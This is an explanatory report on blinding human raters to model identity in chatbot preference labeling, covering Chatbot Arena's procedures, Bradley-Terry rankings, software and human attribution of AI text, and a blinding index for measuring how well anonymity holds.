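# Blinding human raters to model identity and house style in preference labeling

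## How preference labels are collected and what raters are kept from knowing

A preference label records a person's judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better, or that the two are tied. Companies that build chatbots collect these labels in large numbers, as do public websites that rank chatbots. The raters who give the labels may be paid annotators or volunteers who vote on a public site. They usually see the two answers without the names of the models that produced them. Researchers call this blinding, a term from medical trials, and use it so that votes depend on the answers and not on the models' reputations.

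An answer can still reveal which model wrote it. It may contain a name or open with a phrase familiar to regular users of one chatbot. A house style is the set of habits in wording, length, layout and tone that recur in one developer's models. Anything in an answer that reveals its source is an identity leak. Unblinding happens when a rater comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a particular model wrote an answer, whether or not that belief changes the vote.

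### From prompt to recorded vote

In paid annotation, a developer or its contractor recruits the raters and writes their instructions. A rater reads or writes a prompt, reads two answers to it, and marks the better one against criteria such as helpfulness or safety. The pool of raters can be very small. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 338,704 conversations from 143 people in Anthropic HH, the AI company Anthropic's public set of human judgments. That is an average of nearly 2,400 each, enough for a rater to become familiar with how a company's models write. If both answers come from one developer, recognizing the developer gives no reason to favor either. Recognition becomes a problem when the comparison includes a rival's model, or an older and a newer version that raters can tell apart.

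Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in spring 2023, has the most fully documented public procedure for collecting preference labels. Its founders belonged to LMSYS, a research group that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traces to a collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. The site later became a separate project called LMArena, then a company, and is now called Arena.

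A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for one of the two answers, calls it a tie, or marks that "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) described this order at the launch, and Arena's *FAQ* describes the same order today. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) lists what is recorded for each vote: the prompt, the two answers, the names of the two models and the label. The log therefore includes the names from the start, although the voter did not see them when voting.

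Chiang and colleagues chose comparison over grading because a single marking scheme is hard to impose on a large and varied crowd. Later evidence supports this choice. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, apparently because voters' standards had risen. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, so the comparisons stayed stable even as raters became harsher about both answers.

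Arena protects the blinding in several ways besides hiding the names. Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mention a model or a company, such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but Arena leaves those votes out of the official ranking. After every vote the platform draws a new pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Some names shown after a vote are codenames, because developers test unreleased models on the site.

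None of this changes the wording or layout of the answers. Because the models' names are revealed after each vote, a voter who guessed which model wrote an answer learns at once whether the guess was right. Most visitors get very little of this practice, since the 2024 data of Chiang and colleagues held 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people, an average of fewer than three each. A minority get far more. Chen and colleagues could follow 24,508 voter identifiers, derived from network addresses, over at least a month.

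### Reward models and rankings

Developers use preference labels to train reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and the developer then trains a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The whole method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its usual form, training starts from the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores, r1 and r2:

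P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r2 − r1))

Each label then raises the score of the preferred text and lowers that of the other. Public votes can also be used in this process. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of its feedback with model developers to help them build better models. It also sells them analysis. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported 100 million dollars in annualized revenue from a paid evaluation service and more than 10 million comparisons on the site.

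The other use is ranking. Arena fits its ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired contests that gives every contestant one number. With a and b as the numbers for models A and B, the formula in Chiang and colleagues is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is the same curve as before, but with one number for each model instead of each answer. Two models with equal numbers have an even chance of winning a vote against each other. The site fits the curve by finding the numbers that make the votes in its log most probable. Only the differences between numbers matter, so it can set one model's number to zero and measure the others relative to it. Arena first used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which scores move up or down after every game. LMSYS replaced them in December 2023 because the Bradley-Terry fit gave more stable ratings and more precise confidence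 intervals.

The published scores still look like chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, a cosmetic step. To match the chess scale, the fit has to use powers of 10 where the formula above has powers of e. A lead of D points then means

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

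A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of decisive votes, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. The gaps at the top of the table are much smaller. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) was based on 9,241,799 votes for 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520, and the model in fifth place had 1,507. The seven-point gap between the two Google models corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%.

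Arena publishes margins of error with its scores. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduced the previous week's table, in which the margin was ±10 points for Carbon, with 4,273 votes, and ±5 points for Argon, with 20,779. These margins shrink as votes come in because they measure random sampling error. They exclude any bias that many raters share, which does not shrink with more votes.

Such a bias would also affect rankings and reward models differently. In a ranking, it would raise the favored model's score. A reward model is trained on the text of answers, without model names. If raters favor answers they think come from a well-liked chatbot, training will tend to raise the score of whatever tipped them off, perhaps an opening phrase or a way of using headings. A chatbot trained on those scores would then produce more of it.

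### Quality, style and identity

Suppose a rater compares two answers that give the dose of a medicine. If only one is correct and she votes for it because it is correct, she is responding to quality. If both are correct and she prefers the one with short bullet points because it is easier to read, she is responding to style. If she votes for an answer because she thinks it comes from the chatbot she pays for every month, she is responding to a belief about identity, and she would have voted differently on the same words if she had thought they came from another source.

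An experimenter can test for identity bias by keeping the text the same and changing only what raters believe about its source. Any change in the votes is then an effect of that belief. Blinding addresses only identity bias because it leaves the text unchanged, so errors and bullet points affect a blinded rater much as they affect an informed one.

A rater who cannot check a calculation may trust the model with the better record. This is reasonable for a paying customer choosing an answer for her own use, but it harms a ranking because it counts the model's earlier reputation as new evidence. A model could then keep its rank partly because it already had it.

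How to treat style is harder to decide, because a clear layout is part of what makes an answer useful. Even careful raters also differ in taste. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. The raters' agreement on writing style ranged from slightly below chance to about 20 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues argue that votes on such questions are still informative, because a split vote is a sign that the two models are about equally good.

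The argument against counting style is that a developer can easily change a chatbot's layout and win votes without improving its content. Arena has moved partway towards this view by offering style control, a statistical correction for measured differences in style. Whether to count style should depend on the ranking's purpose. A ranking of which chatbots people enjoy using should include how pleasant they are to read, but a buyer who wants to know which model gets more answers right would want that effect removed. There is no comparable reason to keep votes that depend on a guess about which model wrote the answer.

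In practice, it is hard to separate voters' liking for a house style from their recognition of the model that uses it. If answers with a certain kind of heading win more often, voters may like the headings or may recognize the model from them, and the vote log would look the same in both cases.

### When a belief about the author changes a vote

Chen and colleagues write that voters on Arena cannot judge a model by its reputation, since the verdicts are blind. That is true of a voter who has no idea who wrote the answers. For identity bias to get into a blind vote, three conditions have to hold together:

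- The answer carries a cue, such as a name that slipped past the filter or a familiar turn of phrase.
- The rater recognizes the cue, or thinks so. A wrong guess can move a vote as well as a right one.
- The belief changes the vote. A rater may be certain of the author and still choose the better answer.

Ordinary voters meet these conditions only by accident, if at all. Someone who wants to promote a model can look for the cue deliberately, so *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) also treats anonymity as a defense against manipulation.

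A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the effect. Two models are equally good, and without recognition each wins half of the votes, ignoring ties. In 30% of comparisons, the rater recognizes the answer of a model she favors. Half of those votes, or 15% of the total, would otherwise have gone to the other model. Recognition flips one in five of these, or 3% of all votes, so the favored model wins 53% of the time. That gives it a lead of about 21 Elo points over a model of equal quality.

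For unequal models too, the gain in win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters recognize the model, times the share of opposing votes that flip as a result, times the share of votes the model would have lost under perfect blinding. With the numbers above, and assuming the same advantage against every opponent, the gain is equivalent to slightly more than the 20 rating points between first and fifth place on Arena's November leaderboard. With roughly 2,200 votes on the pair, a significance test at the 5% level would have about an 80% chance of indicating a real difference between the two equal models.

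Recognizing a model distorts the ranking less when raters confuse the two models or differ in which one they favor. If the rater has the two models the wrong way round in a third of the recognized comparisons, and so rewards the rival, the net gain falls from three percentage points to one, or about 7 Elo points. If half of the raters who recognize the model like it and half dislike it, the flipped labels cancel out and the ranking is correct. But 3% of the labels are still wrong, and a developer who trains a reward model on them will be training on those errors.

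Most research on the problem studies the conditions one at a time. In model attribution studies, software or people try to name the model that wrote a text, which tests whether answers carry identifying cues and whether readers notice them. Source-label experiments show raters a true or false statement of who wrote an answer, to test whether beliefs about authorship change their votes. Analyses of vote logs look for the combined effect, but the votes look the same whether raters liked an answer or recognized its model. Rewriting or reformatting answers is meant to remove the cues, and screening raters is meant to exclude people who would recognize the models. Asking raters afterwards who they think wrote each answer shows whether the blinding worked.

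## Can software tell which model wrote an unnamed answer?

The accuracy with which software identifies the model behind an unnamed answer is a measure of how strong the cues in the text are. If several models wrote in exactly the same way, no program could do better than guessing, so accuracy above chance means that the text still contains information about its source after the names are removed.

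### Telling known models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chatbots from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each chatbot, trained a classifier on 10,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000. The classifier was a language model that turns text into a list of numbers, with an added layer that uses those numbers to pick one of the five chatbots. It read only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer.

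On the test answers, the classifier named the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When choosing between only two chatbots, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% for ChatGPT and DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini and DeepSeek. On a conference poster about the work, Sun and colleagues give examples of the text involved. They show five replies to a request for a three-sentence joke, none of which contains a name, a heading or a list.

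The prompts came from a collection of mostly synthetic dialogues, so the classifier might have learned patterns specific to those prompts. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from four small open models, by Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral, and tested it on prompts from other collections. It identified the right model 89.9% and 92.4% of the time on two sets of real user conversations, compared with 96.3% on the original kind of prompt and 25% for random guessing.

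Accuracy fell much further for closely related models. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the classifier picked the right one 59.8% of the time, again against 25% by chance. For the two middle sizes alone, it reached 63.1%, against 50% by chance. Sun and colleagues also ran one Llama model under different sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each next word. The classifier told pairs of sampling methods apart with at most 59.6% accuracy, and most results were close to 50%. When it had to choose among five levels of randomness, its accuracy was 37.9%, against 20% by chance. The classifier therefore detected differences between models far more than differences in settings. However, the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) warns that prompts, background instructions and sampling settings can all affect attribution, because they may change the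 statistical patterns it relies on.

Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, got a much lower figure on a harder set of texts. The set had about 3 million texts written by people and 12 older models. Their best classifier was right 71% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing among the 13 classes. The models included two GPT models, two Llama 3 models, two WizardLM models and three from Mistral, and the classifier mostly confused similar models. It was built on BERT, a language model from 2018, but BERT's age probably explains only a small part of the gap, because a BERT classifier scored 91.1% on the five chatbots of Sun and colleagues.

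Arena's November leaderboard lists 427 models, many of which share a developer, so identifying the exact model behind an anonymous answer there would be harder than in either of these tests. But a voter who favors a brand only needs to recognize the developer.

### What survives when the text is changed

To find out which features reveal which model wrote a text, Sun and colleagues varied the texts in several ways, then trained and tested classifiers on the results. They limited length and layout by instructing the models before they wrote, and made the other changes by editing finished answers.

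| Text given to the classifier | Five chatbots of 2024 | Four small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Answers limited to one paragraph of 100 words | not reported | 93.0% |
| Answers written in plain text | not reported | 91.4% |
| Punctuation and layout marks removed | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Layout marks only, all words blanked out | 73.1% | 77.7% |
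| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Chance | 20% | 25% |

Word choice accounts for much of the result. The classifier still identified the right chatbot almost nine times in ten when the words were put in random order, which destroys grammar, argument and layout. A much simpler program that used only single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5% accuracy. It relied partly on phrases that are easy to spot. ChatGPT favored "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often began by referring back to the prompt with "according to the text" or "based on". The program also relied on very common words such as "the", "and", "to" and "of", which Claude used less often than the other four chatbots did.

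The opening of an answer is especially revealing, because a classifier that saw only the first token was right about half the time. ChatGPT tended to bold the key points of numbered lists and add headings, whereas many of Claude's answers had no bold text or headings. A classifier reached 73.1% accuracy from this formatting alone. But removing the formatting and all punctuation from the full answers lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, because the classifier could still identify the model from the words.

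Paraphrasing and translation change the words but mostly keep the content. Sun and colleagues conclude from the high scores that meaning plays a larger part in identification than exact wording. Models differ in what they include. An AI judge asked to compare answers from ChatGPT and Claude described ChatGPT's as detailed and Claude's as concise. However, these tests do not isolate meaning completely, because a paraphrase can keep some of the original vocabulary, and both paraphrases and translations can keep the original lists and headings. Summaries remove much of the detail and structure, which fits the larger fall to 58.1%.

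These figures are also hard to apply to raters because the classifiers for rewritten text learned from thousands of rewritten answers labeled with the correct model. A rater knows a chatbot from its normal answers and has probably never seen them paraphrased. The 91.4% figure shows that paraphrasing leaves information about the source in the text, but someone who knows only the original style might still fail to use it.

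### Naming the developer without a list of candidates

The classifiers above choose from a fixed list and need thousands of examples. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs neither. The researchers gave a single text to a general-purpose AI model, the "detector", and asked it to name the developer, model family and version as precisely as it could. The detector had no web access and no list of possible answers. The texts came from 34 models that 11 developers released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model wrote 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces, apart from a few refusals.

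Three of the five detectors identified the developer of almost every text by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the largest developers. Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 99.8% of these texts, Claude Opus 5.5 for 97.8% and Gemini 4 Argon for 97.5%. For texts by the other eight developers, the best result was 35.1%, by Fable 5.2. The other two detectors, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were far weaker and answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text.

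The detectors were much worse at naming versions. Of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, Fable 5.2 correctly named the exact model for only one. The three strongest detectors tended to name an older model from the same developer instead. Opus 5.5 also recognized the developer of two models released after it. Both findings suggest that a developer's house style carries over from one version to the next, so a chatbot's style can be recognizable in its successor's answers.

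Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each wrongly credited at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Yet Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, an earlier version. Desai and colleagues consider distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another company's model, a likely explanation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing this with Claude.

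A detector may also name a famous developer because it does not recognize the text. Desai and colleagues compared the traits that the detectors gave as reasons for their answers. For most of the open models mistaken for Claude, the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests that Claude was a default guess. For Kimi K3, however, they cited the same dry wit that they found in Claude's own texts.

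Two experiments by Sun and colleagues support the idea that training on another model's output transfers its style. In the first, they trained two base models, one from Meta and one from Google, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5% of the time before this training but only 59.8% of the time afterwards (chance is 50%). In the second, they trained two copies of a Qwen model, one on answers by Llama and the other on answers by Gemma, and a classifier could tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

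Because of these confusions, the detectors named the leading developers too often. Fable 5.2 was right 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI". These percentages depend on the mix of texts, since 21 of the 34 models came from the other eight developers. A voter who confused the models in the same way would judge Kimi K3 by Claude's reputation, which could help or hurt its rating.

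The 98% figure may not hold for chat answers. The stories in the collection of Desai and colleagues had a median length of 2,008 words, and the news articles had a median of 874. Such texts have room for features like a quiet ending or an invented quotation, which an answer about a spreadsheet formula would lack. Shortness alone need not prevent attribution, though. Sun and colleagues tested chat answers, and their classifiers' accuracy leveled off at about 256 tokens. But their chatbots date from 2024 and are older than the models Desai and colleagues tested.

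Desai and colleagues also tested rewriting as a defense, but only for human authors. They told Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the writer's style while keeping the meaning, then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the writer. Unlike the classifiers of Sun and colleagues, these detectors were not trained on rewritten examples. Rewriting lowered their accuracy on a set of private peer reviews from about 41% to about 15%. It helped much less with research papers, where Opus 5.5 named an author of 34.7% of the originals and 31.4% of the rewritten versions. This difference suggests that changing the style helps less when the subject matter points to the writer. It is uncertain how well the same method would hide the source of an AI answer, because a chatbot has no field of research to identify it.

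### Whether AI writing is converging

If all chatbots came to write alike, identity leaks would disappear without any special effort. Desai and colleagues cite several studies from 2026 that report a trend in this direction. According to these studies, different models write very similarly, their stories draw on the same range of plots, and leading models from different companies share a dense style that people find hard to read.

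This is compatible with accurate attribution. Two models can resemble each other in most respects and still differ slightly in many small habits, and software can add those differences up. Suppose that one model uses a certain common word for 5% of its words and another model uses it for 4%. In a 400-word answer, that means about 20 uses against 16, with a typical variation of about 4 in either direction. If the two models are equally likely to be the author and several such cues vary independently, the accuracy of the best guess is roughly

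accuracy ≈ Φ(d√k / 2)

Here k is the number of cues, d is the gap between the models on each cue divided by its typical variation, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. In the example, d is about 0.97, so one cue gives an accuracy of about 69%, and ten cues of the same strength give about 94%. Real style habits are not fully independent, so a program would need more than ten cues to reach 94%, but a text contains hundreds of words that can supply them.

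Sun and colleagues found that different chatbots' answers to the same prompt share vocabulary, but less than two answers by the same chatbot do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average word overlap was 0.50 for different chatbots and 0.66 for the same chatbot.

Desai and colleagues' results rule out complete convergence among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at least in stories, news and opinion pieces. They are consistent with more limited convergence, in which some smaller developers' models have come to write like Claude or GPT. In a blind vote, raters would then guess wrong more often but could still recognize the leading brands.

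The results of 97.1% in 2024 and 98% in 2026 don't show whether attribution has become harder over time, because the two studies used different texts and methods. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes the effect of growing similarity between models as less clear than the basic finding that texts carry signs of their source. There may also be a limit to how similar models become. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* cites 2025 research suggesting that even models trained on identical data can develop distinguishable habits, because training involves random variation.

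### Cues that software can use and raters may miss

These accuracies don't measure how often people can recognize a model, and many of the features useful to software are hard for a person to notice. A rater comparing two answers does not count how often each contains "the", and could learn little from an answer with its words in random order. The detectors of Desai and colleagues mentioned punctuation habits such as Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. A careful editor might notice these, but most people comparing two recipes would not.

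Other cues are easy to see, such as bold headings, a stock opening, stacked adjectives or frequent clichés. The studies show that these features differ between models, but not how much weight a reader would give them. The detectors' explanations are also uncertain evidence, because a model's stated reason for choosing Claude may differ from what produced the choice.

Classifiers and human raters also differ in experience. Sun and colleagues' five-way classifier learned from 50,000 answers labeled with the correct model name, whereas a typical visitor to Chatbot Arena sees only a handful. With only ten training examples, a classifier was still right 40.3% of the time on the four small open models, against 25% by chance. But that classifier started from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast people learn.

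A voter can also use software instead of memory to identify the model, as classifiers built to attack leaderboards do. Identification is easier for someone who picks the prompts. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites LLMmap, a tool that identifies 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight specially designed exchanges. Answers to ordinary prompts provide less information about which model wrote them.

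In one respect, a regular user's task is easier than that of the classifier, which has to tell five chatbots apart. To favor the chatbot she uses every day, she only has to notice that one of the two answers sounds like it. She can compare them side by side, and she may have read hundreds of that chatbot's answers at work. She could therefore do badly on a five-way test and still recognize the one model whose identity would change her vote.

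## How often do people recognize a model or an AI style?

Studies have tested whether readers can tell AI text from human text, and whether they can tell which of several models wrote a text. Only the second skill can unblind a rater who compares two chatbots, because she already knows that both answers come from AI. Most of the research concerns the first skill, but it is still relevant to blinding because it shows how well people notice habits of style and how much practice they need.

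### Telling AI text from human text

The most accurate readers took part in a small study. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read 300 English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and AI models wrote the other half, each from the title, subtitle and length of a published article. The readers decided whether a person or an AI had written each article and explained why in a paragraph, but never learned whether they were right.

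GPT-4o wrote half of the first 60 articles, and people wrote the rest. Four of the readers did not use chatbots for writing. They labeled 56.7% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five others often used chatbots for writing and editing. They identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. Only these five read the remaining 240 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or rewritten to sound more human. The five readers' majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

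The majority vote hides some individual failures. One of the five readers caught only 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study, and none of those the researchers had rewritten to sound human. A preference label usually records one person's judgment, so individual accuracy matters more for blinding than panel accuracy.

A much larger study, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), found no such ability. Its 1,054 participants read short news texts and rated them on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Average ratings did not differ significantly between human and machine texts, or among the six models that wrote the machine texts. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, a decline that Loth and colleagues attribute to fatigue.

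This evidence is weaker than you might expect from the number of participants. About 98% of the texts came from machines. If the judgments had the same mix, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human texts, so a comparison would often miss a moderate difference. The reported counts also conflict. According to the paper, each participant judged at least five texts and the median was 12, but 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people is an average of 2.2. The decline after 30 texts is based on a minority of participants, because three quarters judged 22 or fewer.

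In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 participants hold ten-minute written debates with either another person or GPT-4, then say which they thought it had been. Participants who debated GPT-4 were right about three-quarters of the time, while those who debated a person were right only about half the time. With equal numbers of human and AI opponents, overall accuracy would be about 62%.

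In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) studied 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists. Each participant read three mental health questions from a public forum, each with one answer by a therapist and one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The invitation did not mention AI. After rating the answers, participants saw them again and judged how likely it was that a language model had written each one. They correctly identified the source of both answers about 45% to 60% of the time.

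The researchers calculated a 16% chance of guessing both answers correctly, because two of the five points on the scale counted as correct for each answer (2/5 × 2/5 = 0.16). But a participant who assumed that every pair contained one human and one AI answer would get both right half the time by guessing. The result is therefore good evidence of recognition only if participants did not make that assumption.

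### Why the results disagree

Exposure to AI writing explains much of the difference. The clearest evidence comes from the study by Russell and colleagues, in which two groups of readers judged the same 60 articles. The successful readers knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The others suspected any unusual word, took any neutral tone as a sign of AI, and expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse was true. Some of them used chatbots, but not for writing, so ordinary use may teach people little about style.

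The researchers did not assign people to use chatbots, so the frequent users may already have been more careful readers. Luck is an unlikely explanation, however. Only one of the first five people tested did well, but the researchers then recruited four more with backgrounds similar to that person's, and all four did well.

AI writing is probably easier to recognize in longer texts because they offer more cues, but people can recognize it in short texts too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and most of its opponents still recognized it. Length can also be a cue. In the mental health study, all three chatbots wrote longer answers than the therapists did.

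Results also depend on the type of text and on who wrote the human version. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers recognized 96.3% of the answers by people and 70% of those by chatbots. Scientific abstracts, which follow a fixed format, were much harder to identify. Reviewers in *Confidence without consensus?* recognized 49.3% of the AI-written urology abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, participants correctly attributed 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's. The figure for therapists was about 39% on one case description and 78% on another, so results can depend heavily on which texts researchers choose.

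When people do recognize AI writing, they seem to rely mainly on wording and tone. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked participants to distinguish human online discussions from AI imitations. The most accurate participants mentioned a feature of style in 82.5% of their explanations.

### Telling one model from another

The only figure for how well people tell current-style chatbots apart is informal. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that when Sun and the other researchers tried to distinguish between two models themselves, they were right 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their classifier reached 97% with five models to choose from.

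The university's article does not state how many answers the researchers read, how many researchers took part, which models they compared or how they ran the test. If, for example, someone had named the right model for 26 of 40 answers, the score would be 65%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 78%, which would barely rule out guessing. The researchers had also been studying how the models differ, so their score may be higher than an ordinary rater's. Someone who uses one of the chatbots every day might do better than the researchers did.

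People did worse in a more formal test. In *M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024), doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in language technology tried to name the source of short texts such as encyclopedia entries, Reddit answers and reviews of scientific papers. After seeing five labeled examples, each group chose among four possible sources, one of which was human. Average accuracy was 21.2%, against 25% for guessing, and the best group reached 27.4%. The test used fewer than 200 texts in all, so the average is not clearly different from chance.

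This test is weak evidence about regular users of today's chatbots. The models included text-davinci-003, Dolly-v2 and BLOOMZ, which are several generations old, and five examples are far fewer than the hundreds of answers a regular user may have read. Three of the four groups were not native speakers of English. The test does show that people cannot learn the differences between models from a handful of examples, even when they work in the field.

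There appears to be no large published test of whether raters can name the model behind an ordinary chat answer. Searches of preprints and of PubMed, an index of medical research, found nothing larger than *M4GT-Bench*. Chatbot developers could easily run such a test and may have done so without publishing it. In the missing experiment, people who use one chatbot daily would see pairs of answers to ordinary prompts and say whether either came from that chatbot. Without its results, the share of blind comparisons in which raters recognize a model is unknown.

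The study by Russell and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that a person can be excellent at spotting AI text and still be unable to name the model. Its second batch of AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which four of the five frequent users had never used. Three of those four still caught at least 96.7% of Claude's articles. They must have relied mostly on traits that Claude shares with GPT-4o, which cannot help anyone tell the two apart.

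The fourth reader did worse on Claude's articles. The detection rate fell from 96.7% to 80%, and the share of human articles wrongly flagged rose from zero to 30%. Russell and colleagues attribute the drop to the reader relying heavily on vocabulary without knowing which words Claude overuses. At least some of what people learn from one chatbot therefore seems to be specific to that chatbot or its developer, and that knowledge could unblind a rater.

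Other studies conflict on which model's text people most often recognize as AI. In the urology study, reviewers spotted 40.0% of Claude's abstracts and 56.8% of GPT's. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, which used Japanese texts, participants recognized Claude 3.5 most often, at 56.8%, and GPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot less often. Only 31.5% of participants judged the human texts correctly, so many were inclined to suspect AI. How artificial a model sounds seems to depend on the language and the type of text, and is a poor guide to the model's identity.

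Unlike the readers in these studies, voters on Arena see the models' names after each vote, but no study appears to have measured how fast they improve at recognizing models with this feedback.

### The blinding index

Accuracy is hard to compare between studies because some let people say "don't know" and others force a choice. A blinding index puts the answers on one scale. For a guess between two sources, it is

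index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone asked

Suppose 100 raters are asked which of two models wrote an answer. If 50 are right, 20 are wrong and 30 say they don't know, the index is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30. It would be 1 if everyone were right, 0 if right and wrong guesses were equally common, and −1 if everyone were wrong.

Subtracting the wrong guesses corrects for luck. People guessing blindly between two sources should be right about as often as they are wrong, so if 20 raters guessed wrong, about 20 others probably guessed right by luck. That leaves about 30 of the 50 correct raters who knew the answer. The "don't know" answers stay in the denominator because those raters remained blinded. Leaving them out would give an accuracy of 50/70, or 71%, which describes only the raters who guessed.

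In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, clinicians rated advice for patients without being told whether an AI or another clinician had written it. They named the right source for 697 of 864 ratings and the wrong one for 100, and were unsure about 67. The index is (697 − 100) / 864 = 0.69. Five of the six clinicians were right in at least 82% of their definite guesses, and the sixth did no better than chance.

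The index can also be negative. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, three raters compared 18 pairs of treatment plans, each with one plan by ChatGPT and one by an expert. They mistook the expert's plan for ChatGPT's in 37 of 54 attempts.

The table gives the index for several of the studies above, calculated from their published results. All of these studies tested whether people could tell AI text from human text.

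| Study and readers | Right | Wrong | Not sure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, frequent users, GPT-4o articles | 94.4% | 5.6% | no such option | 0.89 |
| Diabetes advice, clinicians | 80.7% | 11.6% | 7.8% | 0.69 |
| Retina answers, readers | 83.1% | 16.9% | none reported | 0.66 |
| Russell and colleagues, other readers, GPT-4o articles | 52.5% | 47.5% | no such option | 0.05 |
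| Urology abstracts, reviewers | 51.0% | 46.0% | 2.9% | 0.05 |
| Body dysmorphic disorder plans, raters | 31.5% | 68.5% | none reported | −0.37 |

If the Carnegie Mellon researchers answered every time, their 60% to 70% accuracy in telling two models apart corresponds to an index of 0.20 to 0.40.

A single index can hide a tendency to give the same answer every time. Someone who always says "AI" scores 1 on AI texts and −1 on human texts. In the debates, the index was about 0.5 for AI opponents and about 0 for human ones. Calculating the index separately for each model's answers is therefore useful when comparing two chatbots, because raters may recognize one house style well but not the other.

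### Correct guesses without recognition

A rater can name the right model without recognizing its style. Suppose she cannot tell two models apart but believes that model A is stronger. After each vote, she guesses that the answer she preferred came from A. If A writes the better answer in 70 of 100 comparisons, she will be right 70 times and wrong 30 times, for an index of 0.40. But she made each guess after judging the answers, so it did not affect her judgment.

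The comparisons that A loses help separate the two explanations. A rater who assumes that the answer they prefer is A's will be wrong in all of them, but one who knows A's style will still recognize many of its losing answers.

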